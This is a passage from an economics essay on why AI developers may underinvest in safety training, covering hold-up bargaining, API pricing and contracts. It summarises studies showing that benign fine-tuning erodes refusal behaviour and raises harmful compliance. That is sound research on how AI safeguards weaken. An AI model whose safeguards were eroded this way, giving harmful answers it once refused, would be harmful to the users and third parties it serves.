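General refusal training has the highest λ, since almost every customer wants a model that turns down dangerous requests. Safety training for a single field has a lower λ. Hospitals, insurers and pharmacies would value a model that knows when to send someone to a doctor, but a travel agency would pay almost nothing for it.

For a custom model, λ is close to 0. In 2024, OpenAI offered to have its own researchers build models for individual clients. Safety work that fits one client's rules and private records has little use anywhere else. Neither does monitoring built into one integration, such as a check that compares a chatbot's promises with a particular agency's booking system. If the agency changes its booking software, the check may become worthless even to the agency.

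If the developer pays first and bargains later, the theory predicts the largest shortfall in custom work, where λ is lowest. But custom work is the easiest to pay for in advance, because there is only one client and it knows what it is ordering. Field-specific training may therefore have the largest shortfall in practice. Many hospitals would benefit from it, but no single hospital gains enough to pay for it alone, and the developer can't recover the cost from customers in other fields.

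### Many customers, separate bargains

General training can be exposed to hold-up even when many customers use it, because λ measures what the developer could earn by replacing a customer, not how many other customers it has. A printing press that stops working for one publisher can work for another, but a model can serve everyone at once, so losing one customer doesn't free it to serve another. If a travel agency leaves, a bank using the same model keeps paying what it paid before. The developer loses the agency's whole fee, and its λ in that negotiation may be close to 0.

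Suppose a developer spends s on safety training, ten deployers each gain 2√s from it, and each bargains separately after the developer has paid. Each deployer keeps half its gain, so the developer collects √s from each, or 10√s in total. It therefore spends 25, the same as it would with one deployer that gained 20√s. Tsoy reaches the same conclusion in a richer model.

A shortage of computing power could change this, because a developer that is turning customers away for lack of chips can sell another customer the capacity that the agency gives up. The model then becomes more like the press. The developer would also lose less if the agency's travellers moved to rival agencies that use the same model.

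Oexl (2018), in *Relationship-Specific Investment and Multiple Interested Parties*, analyses a seller with several buyers who all want better quality. The buyers can see the quality, but a court can't verify it. Suppose two buyers each value a good product at 70 and a poor one at nothing, other customers would pay 10 for a good one, and quality costs the seller 60. Under separate contracts, each buyer can insist on the market price of 10 once the seller has invested. The seller would collect only 20, so it doesn't invest, even though a good product would be worth 140 to the two buyers together.

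Oexl's solution is to link the contracts. Each buyer may buy at 10 after inspecting the product, and if the first one buys, the second owes the seller an extra 50. The seller now collects 70 for good quality and makes a profit of 10. The first buyer can compensate the second with a payment at the start. The arrangement works because a court can verify a purchase even when it can't verify quality. It fails if the buyers collude to avoid the extra payment, or if the seller bribes the first buyer to accept a poor product.

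In AI, a bank with its own testers could be the first buyer, and smaller firms could promise to pay more if the bank signed. But the bank might choose a model because it is cheap or good at coding, so its purchase would be a much weaker sign of safety than the first buyer's purchase is of quality in Oexl's model.

### How much survives ordinary fine-tuning

Well-meant fine-tuning can weaken safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers, then tested them with 330 harmful instructions. After one pass through a collection called Alpaca, the share of harmful instructions that drew answers with the highest harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Mixing in safety examples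 helped, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's share was still 22.1% with 1,000 of them.

Later work shows that the damage varies a great deal. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) produced 235 conversational versions of four open-weight models, using four fine-tuning methods that use little compute and leave most of the model unchanged. Llama's safety stayed fairly stable, Qwen's improved slightly and Gemma's fell the most. Mistral's varied most, and its makers describe no safety-specific training that fine-tuning could have eroded. Methods that add small trainable parts inside the model generally did less damage than methods that train a hidden prefix to the user's prompt.

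The type of data also affects how well refusals survive fine-tuning. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The main experiment used a fine-tuning method that needs little compute on seven of the models. There, training on general instructions from Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions, with a median rise in compliance of 22 points. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, although maths raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model. Fine-tuning the whole model weakened refusals more, raising compliance to between 41% and 84% in the two models tested this way.

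Taraghi and colleagues found no significant difference in safety between models fine-tuned on conversational data and on coding data. This does not necessarily conflict with the point above, because their coding data came from CodeAlpaca, and Cao and colleagues count a collection of the same name among the instruction-style sets that weaken refusals. If a travel agency trains a chatbot on past customer conversations, its data is probably closer to these sets than to maths problems, so the agency should expect some erosion of safety.

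Cao and colleagues also built probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in the original models. At the end of the request, the same probes worked almost perfectly on every fine-tuned version. But just before the answer begins, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. The information that a request is harmful is still present in the weakened versions, but it seems to influence the answer less.

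*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. After models were trained on just 100 harmless examples, their share of unsafe answers rose from almost zero to as much as 85.7%, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A deployer that checks only whether its chatbot still does its job could easily miss the rise in unsafe answers, though a few safety examples can restore the refusals.

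Testing a fine-tuned model once isn't enough. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, repeating the same training with a different random seed changed compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Canadian government study, recommends fine-tuning and testing several times, under the different settings users might choose. A large bank could afford that more easily than a travel agency.

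Training a model in medicine doesn't automatically make it safer in that field. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the general model Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and a medical version scored 4.50. The drop was larger for a model four times the size. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. One family of medical models became safer and three became less safe, so medical models can be made safer, but someone has to pay for that separately.

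Apart from the test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, most of this evidence comes from open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. It may not apply equally to the largest commercial models.

### Training that lasts longer

Developers usually add safety training after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Several groups have tried building safety into pretraining instead. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues filtered and rewrote harmful web text and added examples of refusals, which cut the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models pretrained on positive writing about AI remained better behaved than others after identical later training.

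However, pretraining for safety is expensive, has to be repeated for each new model and can make the model less useful, according to Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Can Native Safety Travel?*. They tried to avoid these problems by having a small safety-pretrained model correct the answers of an ordinary one. With this method, later fine-tuning on maths problems raised the success rate of harmful requests by 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 with ordinary safety training. The corrected model scored 48.20% on tests of general ability, while the small model scored 27.42%. Fine-tuning on maths is a fairly gentle test of safety training, though, since it rarely weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

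If this method works at larger scale, one company could pay for safety pretraining and many could reuse it. That would save money, but a developer that released such a model would also help its rivals, who could reuse the pretraining without sharing its cost.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, inserted short safety verdicts between passages of the pretraining text. They compared this with filtering in an artificial medical world, where they could control everything a small model learned. When they removed only the harmful instructions, the model still answered 43.20% of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of harmful outcomes almost eliminated these answers but lowered accuracy on safe questions to 53.89%. With the inserted verdicts, the model answered 2.20% of harmful requests and correctly answered 75.00% of safe questions.

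Some safety measures that survive fine-tuning take little compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The gap in knowledge lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as long as safeguards added later. Hold-up is unlikely to stop a developer from making such a small investment. But filtering works by keeping a model ignorant of a subject, so it wouldn't help a travel agency whose chatbot needs to know the law and still avoid giving legal advice.

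### What erosion does to the developer's incentive

Suppose half the value of safety training comes from deployers that fine-tune, and fine-tuning destroys 60% of that half. The training is worth 14√s instead of 20√s. A developer that keeps half the value cuts its spending from 25 to 12.25. But the jointly best amount also falls, from 100 to 49, so the developer still spends a quarter of that amount. Its lower spending is mostly a sensible response to training that doesn't last, and the hold-up problem is proportionally no worse.

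When the developer could pay to stop fine-tuning from eroding safety training, that erosion makes hold-up more damaging. In this example, making the training fully durable would raise the developer's profit by 12.75 and the joint gain of the developer and deployers by 38.25. If durability costs 20, it is worth buying for the two sides together, but the developer won't buy it because the deployers would keep most of the benefit.

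A deployer that tests its fine-tuned model and can restore refusals with a few examples has little reason to pay for safety training that survives fine-tuning. Deployers that never test would gain the most from such training, but they don't know they have a problem. A developer might therefore find few buyers for it, even if it could keep the entire price.

Taraghi and colleagues advise companies to start from a well-aligned model, which would reward developers of such models if buyers followed the advice. But to compare how well the candidates' alignment survives fine-tuning, a buyer has to fine-tune each one several times. Qi and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may also break the causal link between the developer and a later harm, so the developer may fear liability less and have less reason to worry about what customers do to its safety training.

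### Who holds the weights, screens the data and tests the result

When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Qi and colleagues described how this worked in 2023. The customer uploaded its data, the developer trained the model on its own computers, and the customer got access to the finished model. OpenAI screened the uploaded data for harmful content.

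Screening does little to prevent accidental erosion, because the data are harmless. Guo and colleagues found comparable damage from randomly chosen examples and from examples picked to conflict as little as possible with safety training, so removing a few unusual examples wouldn't prevent it. Changing the training works better. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested methods for learning new tasks without losing old behaviour, and found that these methods preserved safety during training on maths, sentiment and code. Whoever runs the training has to apply them, and for a hosted model that is the developer.

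Responsibility for testing the fine-tuned model is harder to assign. Qi and colleagues wrote that a company building a tutoring app "must make the same safety investment as the original model". A small company could hardly afford this, and repeating the developer's work would waste money. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, add that deployers may lack the access or information they need to find the risks they have created. OpenAI has also scheduled its own platform for testing models to shut down on 30 November 2026 and directed customers to a separate tool, Promptfoo.

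With an open-weight model, the deployer holds the weights and does the fine-tuning itself, subject to any conditions in the licence. The developer doesn't see the data or have to approve the result. Taraghi and colleagues retrieved settings files for almost 50,000 models that people had adapted with low-compute fine-tuning methods and shared on Hugging Face. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes how companies considering such models must choose whether to use, block or try to patch them, often with incomplete information about how they were trained.

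### The end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning, according to its *Deprecations* page. By 2024, customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models with the service. OpenAI closed it on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027.

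Existing fine-tuned models keep working only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January, so a customer that fine-tunes one of them on the last possible day can use the result for about a week. OpenAI had already scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several other models for removal on 23 October.

OpenAI announced the January retirements on 14 October, three months ahead. Its general policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one customer said they had expected six months' notice, and another asked whether the money and computing spent on a fine-tuned model would go to waste. As for OpenAI's reasons, one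 customer suspected a shortage of computing power, and another, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, thought the company might be saving money.

Much of what these customers spent was specific to OpenAI. They can reuse their training examples with another supplier, but not the trained model, because OpenAI holds the weights. An agency that expects this to happen again will favour work it can move, such as written instructions and filters that run outside the model.

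The change could strengthen the developer's incentive to do safety training, because customers who no longer fine-tune don't erode that training, and more of it reaches the finished product. But these customers also lose one way to make up for safety training the developer doesn't do. In the earlier example with ten travel agencies, the developer trained to 6.25 points and the agencies added their own data to reach a safety level of 6. If the agencies can't add data, the developer trains to about 20 points under Tsoy's formula, because its training now prevents accidents rather than only saving the agencies money on data. The safety level still falls from 6 to about 4.5.

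The total cost of data and accidents falls only slightly, from about 100 to 99. The agencies together end up about 7 better off and the developer about 6.5 worse off, so a wish to save on safety training wouldn't explain OpenAI's decision. These figures assume that the agencies can make the chatbot safer only by fine-tuning it. Filters and careful instructions would make the drop in safety smaller.

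Agencies that still want to fine-tune can move to open-weight models. No supplier can then switch off their fine-tuned versions, but the agencies have to prevent and repair any erosion of safety training themselves. A developer that gives its weights away usually collects no access fee from the agencies that run them, so it can't use such fees to recover the cost of more durable safety training.

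## What API prices show about who keeps the gains

Developers publish their API prices, so these are the easiest evidence to check on who benefits when a model improves. If deployers keep part of the gain, as in Tsoy's model, a developer that makes its model safer can raise its fee by only part of what its customers save. If deployers are held up, fees should rise after deployers have built on a model, their margins should be thin and few of them should switch. If markets already reward safety, safer models should cost more, or sell better at the same price. If free-riding and harm to outsiders cause the underinvestment, margins and switching could follow almost any pattern, but prices should not reflect harm that customers don't pay for.

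API prices show what the developer receives, but not what the deployer gains. Suppose a travel agency runs a chatbot on a developer's model and pays $100 for access that costs the developer $20 to provide, a margin of 80%. If the chatbot is worth $120 to the agency, the joint gain is $100 and the developer keeps 80% of it. If it is worth $500, the joint gain is $480 and the developer keeps 17%, even though the price and margin are the same.

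### A thousandfold fall in price

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed public figures. It combines prices and usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace where businesses can reach hundreds of models through one connection, with records of what firms used on Microsoft's Azure cloud up to June 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app builders and young companies, and programming makes up nearly half of their recent use. A 2026 version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* uses only the OpenRouter data.

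The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Economists quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* credit more efficient models, cheaper serving and competition. The first two lower the developer's costs, so prices can fall without changing anyone's share. A developer whose cost falls from 10 to 1 and whose price falls from 20 to 2 still has a 50% margin.

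The fall in prices means a developer has little time to earn back what it spent on a particular model. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed that February. Safety data and methods that carry over to the next model are therefore a better investment than work that has to be repeated each time.

Customers mostly used the lower prices to buy better models, so the average price they paid stayed fairly stable during 2025, at around $1 per million tokens of input and between $2 and $4 per million tokens of output. Developers of closed models, whose weights are not public, also rarely changed a price after launch. The usage-weighted chance of a price change in a given week was 0.9% for closed models and 10.5% for open ones. New versions often launched at the old version's price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

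A developer can keep some of the gains from a safer version even if the price stays the same, because the old version would have become harder to sell. Suppose competition would have pushed the old version's price from $3 per million tokens down to $1, and the improved version still sells for $3. The improvement has then earned the developer $2 per million tokens. To measure the developer's share, a researcher would have to estimate what the unimproved model would have sold for.

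Prices became less rigid in the summer of 2026, at least for cheaper models. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna in June at $1 per million input tokens and cut the price to $0.20 five weeks later (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Woolf points out that at the old price, Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. But the larger GPT-5.6 Sol launched at the same $5 as its predecessor. Competition seems to limit what developers can charge for small models much more than for their best ones.

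### Why open models cost so much less

Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score on a combined test of capability, but closed models still accounted for most of the usage. Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December.

Many customers will evidently pay several times as much for a closed model, so its developer can't be a very weak bargainer. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss important abilities, or that customers may distrust open models because of privacy, brand or poor support. Safer behaviour could be another reason, but the data don't separate it from the others.

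The gap also reflects who has to recover the cost of training. Anyone with enough chips can host an open model without paying for its training. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that companies hosting Meta's Llama 3 models charged less than twice what they would pay to rent the chips. A closed developer that had to match such prices would have little left to pay for training, including safety training.

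Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open models can cap what AI companies charge without winning market share. The effect on safety investment depends on whether the cap also applies to improvements. In the bargaining that Inderst and Wey describe, it doesn't, so a closed developer whose fee is capped would still keep the whole value of safer behaviour. But the developer would lose that extra income if the open model soon gained the same improvement.

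Demirer and colleagues also estimate how usage responds to price. Their preferred elasticity is −1.11, meaning that a 1% higher price goes with about 1.1% fewer tokens. The estimate comes only from different hosts of the same open models, so it doesn't measure developers' market power or show how a closed developer's customers would react to a price rise.

The elasticity estimate is doubtful even as a guide to the hosts' own pricing power. By the standard formula, a seller facing an elasticity of size ε maximizes profit by charging ε/(ε − 1) times its cost. At 1.11, that is about ten times cost, but the Llama hosts charged less than twice their chip costs. The estimate uses day-to-day price changes, and many customers would probably take longer than a day to switch hosts. OpenRouter also chooses the host automatically for some requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes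 from its software.

### Whether customers switch

In the Azure records, more than half of the firms used a single model in any given month. The share using several rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still relied on one model for over 90% of their use. This pattern at first seems to support the idea that deployers are stuck with their supplier.

A firm with a favourite model would look the same in these data as a firm that couldn't switch models. Azure also offered few closed models besides OpenAI's during this period, so a business that bought Claude from another cloud company could appear to use only one model.

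The rapid turnover on OpenRouter points the other way, though part of it comes from customers upgrading to a newer model from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rival models barely changed. An agency that upgrades this way has to repeat some of its tests but still bargains with the same company. Shares also shifted between developers. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter peaked at 50% in early 2025, and by the middle of the year Google led with just over 40%.

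Price can also lead large customers to switch AI providers. In May 2026 Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of hundreds of engineers at Rippling, a software company, and OpenAI's did 16%. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that the positions have since reversed and connects the change to OpenAI's lower prices. Parekh adds that OpenAI has given discounts to Replit, DataCamp and a US bank. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors that customers pay mainly for what they use and that long-term contracts don't cover much of its revenue.

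So a developer can lose a big customer within months, which weakens the case that deployers are generally trapped. But Rippling's engineers were choosing a tool for their own work, and replacing the model inside a chatbot that thousands of travellers use takes much more testing. The switch is also weak evidence that markets reward safety, because Rippling was attracted by a lower price.

### Why a developer can't charge everyone full value

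Small customers choose from a developer's price list, though large ones may negotiate. In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) work out the most profitable price list for a developer with no competitors. They assume that the developer sells tokens for using the model and for fine-tuning it, and that customers know how much accurate answers are worth to them but the developer doesn't.

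If the developer charged every customer the full value of its package, a customer with valuable uses would buy a cheaper package meant for somebody else. The developer has to leave that customer enough of the gain to make the larger package attractive. The best menu combines an upfront payment with a price per token, and each customer picks a combination. The price per token is the developer's cost multiplied by

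m(θ) = θ / (θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ))

Here θ summarises how much a customer values the model across all its tasks. F(θ) is the share of customers with a lower θ, and f(θ) measures how common customers are around that value. For the highest-value customer, F is 1, so m is 1 and the developer sells tokens at production cost. Its profit from that customer comes from the upfront payment.

In the worked example, each customer has a θ between 0 and 1. The developer sells nothing to customers with θ below 1/3, because serving them would force it to charge others less. Customers with θ above 2/3 also buy fine-tuning. A customer with θ = 1/2 pays twice the cost of each token plus a small upfront sum, and keeps 22% of the joint gain after these payments, while a customer with θ = 1 keeps two-thirds.

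The pricing model takes the quality of the original training as given, but the example gives a rough estimate of what the developer would gain by improving it. If safety training made every use of the foundation model 1% more valuable and the developer adjusted its menu, the developer would collect about 60% of the combined gain, including the benefit from extra use, and customers would keep the rest. In the earlier illustration, a developer with a 60% share would spend 36 on training when 100 was best.

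That percentage depends on distributions chosen to make the example easy to solve, so it isn't an estimate for any real company. But the example does show that a developer can underinvest even if customers don't bargain, because it can't tell which agencies would lose the most from a bad answer. Better information about customers' accident costs would help the developer charge for safety, although agencies that expected to pay more would have a reason to hide those costs.

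*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, revised in March 2026, finds that the best menu consists of committed-spend contracts, in which a customer pays for a budget in advance and spends it on tokens priced at cost. The developer earns its profit on the commitment, which works much like the subscription fee that encouraged training in Tsoy's model. A researcher who saw only the token price would wrongly conclude that the developer made no profit.

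Developers publish prices well above cost but keep the terms of large private deals secret. The prices on OpenRouter therefore leave out negotiated discounts, and hold-up is most likely in the negotiations over these private deals.

In slides about their model, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin add an open model that hosts sell at cost. Low-value customers use only the open model. The developer sells a middle group just enough capacity that they don't also want open-model tokens, and it sells high-value customers more. The slides leave investment incentives to future work, but a possible extension of their results is that a developer might find it most profitable to train for the problems of banks and hospitals, and leave smaller businesses with whatever safety the open model provides.

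### Margins at both ends of the chain

Anthropic seems to keep a large part of what customers pay for its API. Huxiu's *我每月花5000元养AI，Anthropic拿走了80%毛利* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates Anthropic's gross margin at over 80% on the API and about 65% for the whole company. In 2024 the company's margin was −94%, so it spent $194 on direct costs for every $100 of revenue. Huxiu concludes that Anthropic kept most of the savings from cheaper computing.

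That counts against the idea that customers have pushed Anthropic's prices down to its running costs. But gross margins exclude training, the sunk cost that a developer has to recover in the hold-up argument. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of about $17 billion, mainly because of computing costs. The loss doesn't prove that its earlier training failed to pay for itself, since much of the current spending is presumably for models it hasn't sold yet.

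A supplier can earn a high margin while charging low prices. Huxiu puts the margin on the main version of DeepSeek's V4 at 70% to 80%, although DeepSeek is among the cheapest suppliers.

Further down the chain, Cursor had grown quickly while selling at a loss. Newcomer reported that heavy use by some individual subscribers left Cursor with huge computing bills from Anthropic, while its business contracts did much better. In the quarter ending in January 2026, its gross margin was −23%, according to The Information, so it spent $123 on direct costs for every $100 of sales. Some startups also count part of their model costs as marketing, which makes their gross margins look better than they are.

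Cursor moved most customers to usage-based billing in 2025, and the higher bills arrived when contracts came up for renewal. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, describes a consulting firm that had paid about $200,000 for 800 licences. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage, and the firm bargained the price down to $250,000. The drug company Sanofi faced a renewal price about five times higher than the year before. Its chief digital officer said he got a better deal from Claude Code, Anthropic's competing product.

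This looks like a deployer caught between an expensive supplier and customers who can leave. It is weaker evidence of hold-up, which would require Anthropic or OpenAI to have worsened its terms after Cursor built on their models. Published prices for closed models instead mostly stayed the same or fell. A simpler explanation is that Cursor sold heavy users a flat subscription for less than it cost to serve them, so those users received much of the gain and Cursor's investors paid for it.

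In July 2026, Cursor launched a plan in India for about $7 a month that runs on its own models. Popa (2026), in *Cursor's $7 India plan runs on its own AI models*, explains that the company could afford this price by leaving out OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Few deployers can train a substitute for their supplier's model. A deployer that pays its supplier more than it earns will find it hard to fund its own safety tests, whoever is to blame for the loss.

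### Whether safety earns a higher price

Neither Demirer and colleagues nor Bergemann and colleagues measure safety, and there may be no published estimate of what customers pay for a safer model. OpenRouter's figures by type of use offer a small hint. Customers paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens for legal work, compared with $1.40 for improving a website's position in search results. If buyers paid extra to avoid costly mistakes, we should see it in legal work. But start-ups sorting documents in bulk may account for much of that work, and law firms may buy their AI elsewhere.

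A better test could start from the regression that Demirer and colleagues ran on 152 models. In its simplest form, one more point on the capability index goes with a 3.9% higher price. A researcher could add a safety score:

log(price) = a + b·safety + c·capability + d·open + e·reliability + g·legal cover + error

If b were 0.02, a model with a safety score one point higher would cost about 2% more, other things being equal. The score should come from independent tests and count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, because a model that refused every request would give no harmful answers but would be useless.

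Capability would be the hardest to separate from safety. Companies with large budgets tend to build models that are both more capable and better behaved, and a capable model may give safer advice because it understands the question. Reliability causes a similar problem, since a business might pay for a service with a safer model because the service rarely goes down. Legal cover, such as a promise to pay if someone sues the customer, could raise the price of a model that behaves no better than its rivals.

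Comparing models from the same developer would remove differences in brand, support and most legal terms. But new closed versions often launch at the old price, so the comparison could easily show no premium for safety even if customers cared a great deal about it. Researchers should therefore also test whether safer models get more usage at a given price. A good time to do this would be when an unexpected safety result is published, provided that nothing else about the model changed that week.

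Open models allow a cleaner comparison because several companies host the same weights. If some hosts added a safety filter and others didn't, a researcher could compare their prices and usage after adjusting for speed and reliability. This would measure demand for filters rather than for safety training, but it would at least show whether OpenRouter's customers pay for protection they can see.

Even a reliable estimate of the premium wouldn't show the developer's bargaining share. Suppose a safer model saves a travel agency $10,000 a year in refunds and complaints, and the agency's bill rises by $4,000. If the safer model costs no more to run, the developer has kept 40% of the gain. Calculating that share requires the agency's actual bill and its records of refunds and complaints, which aren't in a public price list.

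## Can contracts and licences pay for safety?

Two firms can avoid bargaining over sunk costs by signing a long-term contract before either invests. How well this works depends on who benefits from the investment. Under a fixed price, a developer that makes its model cheaper to run keeps the saving, but if it makes the model safer, the travel agency has fewer accidents for the same price and keeps the whole benefit. Economists call the safety work a cooperative investment because it directly benefits the investor's trading partner.

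### A fixed price for cheaper computing

*Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) studies a seller that can invest to lower its production costs. The seller and the buyer first agree on a quantity and a price. The seller then invests, both sides learn how much the buyer needs, and they renegotiate if the agreed quantity turns out to be wrong.

Suppose an agency will need either 50 or 150 blocks of tokens, with equal probability, and the developer can lower its cost per block by 0.2√s by spending s on efficiency. The agency needs 100 blocks on average, so the expected saving is 20√s and the best level of spending is 100, as in the earlier illustration. With no contract and an even split, the developer keeps only half the saving, so it spends 25.

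Now suppose they sign for 100 blocks, and a court would order them to carry out the contract if they couldn't agree on a change. If the agency then needs 150, the developer keeps the full saving on the first 100 blocks but only half the saving on the other 50. In total it keeps the equivalent of the saving on 125 blocks, and Edlin and Reichelstein call the lost saving on the other 25 a "holdup tax".

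If the agency needs only 50 blocks, it has to pay the developer to release it from the rest. A developer with low costs can ask for more, because producing the unwanted blocks would cost it so little. The developer ends up with the equivalent of the saving on 75 blocks while producing 50, and the excess is a "breach subsidy". Since 125 and 75 average 100, the developer's expected return is exactly right and it spends 100.

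The firms don't need to know in advance which of them will be the stronger bargainer. A developer that gets only 20% of the gains from renegotiating would earn the saving on either 110 or 90 blocks, which still averages 100.

Courts award damages more often than they order a party to perform. The agency can then cancel some blocks, provided it leaves the developer as well off as if it had bought them all. This overprotects the developer, so the developer would spend about 127. Contracting for about 83 blocks corrects this, although the court has to estimate the developer's costs. Damages also work poorly when both sides invest, such as when a deployer adds its own safety training.

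### The same contract for safety

One change to the example shows what goes wrong with safety. Spending s now makes each block worth 0.2√s more to the agency, because its chatbot causes fewer accidents, but doesn't affect the developer's costs.

With no contract, the developer still gets half the benefit through bargaining and spends 25. With a contract for 100 blocks, it receives the same price for those blocks however safe they are. It can charge for safety only if the agency needs 150 blocks, and then it gets half the benefit on the extra 50. Its spending falls to about 1.6. A contract for fewer blocks reduces spending by less, and the best contract covers no blocks.

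In *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (1999), Che and Hausch prove that if an investment benefits only the investor's partner, and the two sides can't commit not to renegotiate, then no contract does better than waiting to bargain until after the investment is made.

More ingenious contracts fail because the parties can renegotiate. Suppose the agency has an option to buy access for 200, which is what the training is worth if the developer spends 100. The agency could collect its share of the gain as a payment at the start. If the option's terms were final, a developer that spent less would lose the sale, so it would spend the full 100. But once the training exists, the agency can decline the option and ask for a better price. If they then split the value evenly, a developer that spent 100 gets 100 and makes no profit, while one that spent 25 on training worth 100 gets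 50 and makes 25. The developer therefore spends 25, just as it would without the option.

Some economists think this is too pessimistic. *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Threat-Point Effect* (Itoh and Morita, 2011) reviews an argument that the developer can refuse to renegotiate, because the agency would rather use its option at the last moment than lose the model. This works if waiting causes no losses, but hold-up returns if delay causes losses and the bargaining can continue for long enough.

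### Making the developer pay for accidents

Safety training is mostly a cooperative investment. In Tsoy's basic model it is entirely cooperative, because the deployer bears all the accident costs. In practice the developer also benefits, through its reputation and its own products, so Che and Hausch's result probably overstates the difficulty.

A contract can also change who benefits from preventing accidents. If the firms fix the fee before training starts and the developer agrees to cover all the agency's accident costs, preventing accidents saves the developer money, just as efficient computing does, and it spends 100. If it covers only half the costs, it spends 25, which is no better than when the firms bargain over the fee afterwards. Tsoy found that moving liability to the developer didn't change its training, but in that study the firms negotiate the fee after training, so deployers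 can bargain for part of the saving.

If the developer covers the full cost of accidents, the agency has little reason to write careful instructions or test its chatbot. The developer could reimburse the agency only for accidents caused by the model itself, but then the two would argue about the cause of every accident. Such a clause works better for failures that anyone can reproduce on the unmodified model than for bad advice about a particular agency's cancellation terms.

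### Tests and refunds

A contract could instead require the model to pass a safety test. Stremitzer (2008), in *Standard Breach Remedies, Quality Thresholds, and Cooperative Investments*, shows that a minimum quality can restore the right level of cooperative investment even if a court can't measure quality precisely, because the court only has to decide whether the product meets the minimum. If it doesn't, the buyer can either enforce the contract or get its money back. Stremitzer argues that courts must already be able to make some judgement of this kind, since otherwise they couldn't tell whether a seller had delivered the product or something else.

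Suppose the developer has to spend 100 to pass the test, and the agency must then pay 135, which gives the developer a profit of 35. If the developer fails, the agency can abandon the contract and bargain from scratch, which leaves the developer with at most 25. The developer therefore spends 100, and the agency gains 65 instead of the 50 it would get without a contract.

This solution is weak because safety has many aspects. Stremitzer acknowledges that the problem Che and Hausch found returns if a court ignores some aspects of quality. Suppose the developer should ideally spend 50 on behaviour that the test measures and 50 on behaviour that it doesn't. If the fee depends only on passing the test, the developer spends 50 on the measured behaviour and nothing on the rest. The training is then worth 100 and costs 50, for a net gain of 50. The net gain without any contract was 75, so a contract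 based on a narrow test can be worse than no contract.

A good safety test for a travel chatbot would have to cover dangerous requests, unnecessary refusals, legal advice and attempts to trick it into giving refunds. An independent laboratory could write fresh questions for each model so the developer couldn't train on them. Such a test would be expensive for one travel agency, but thousands of deployers could refer to the same test in their contracts.

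### Combining a contract with trust

A fixed price can encourage cooperative investments when the parties deal repeatedly, even if it would not in a single deal. Itoh and Morita give the example of pens printed with a customer's logo, which are worth more to that customer but less to everyone else.

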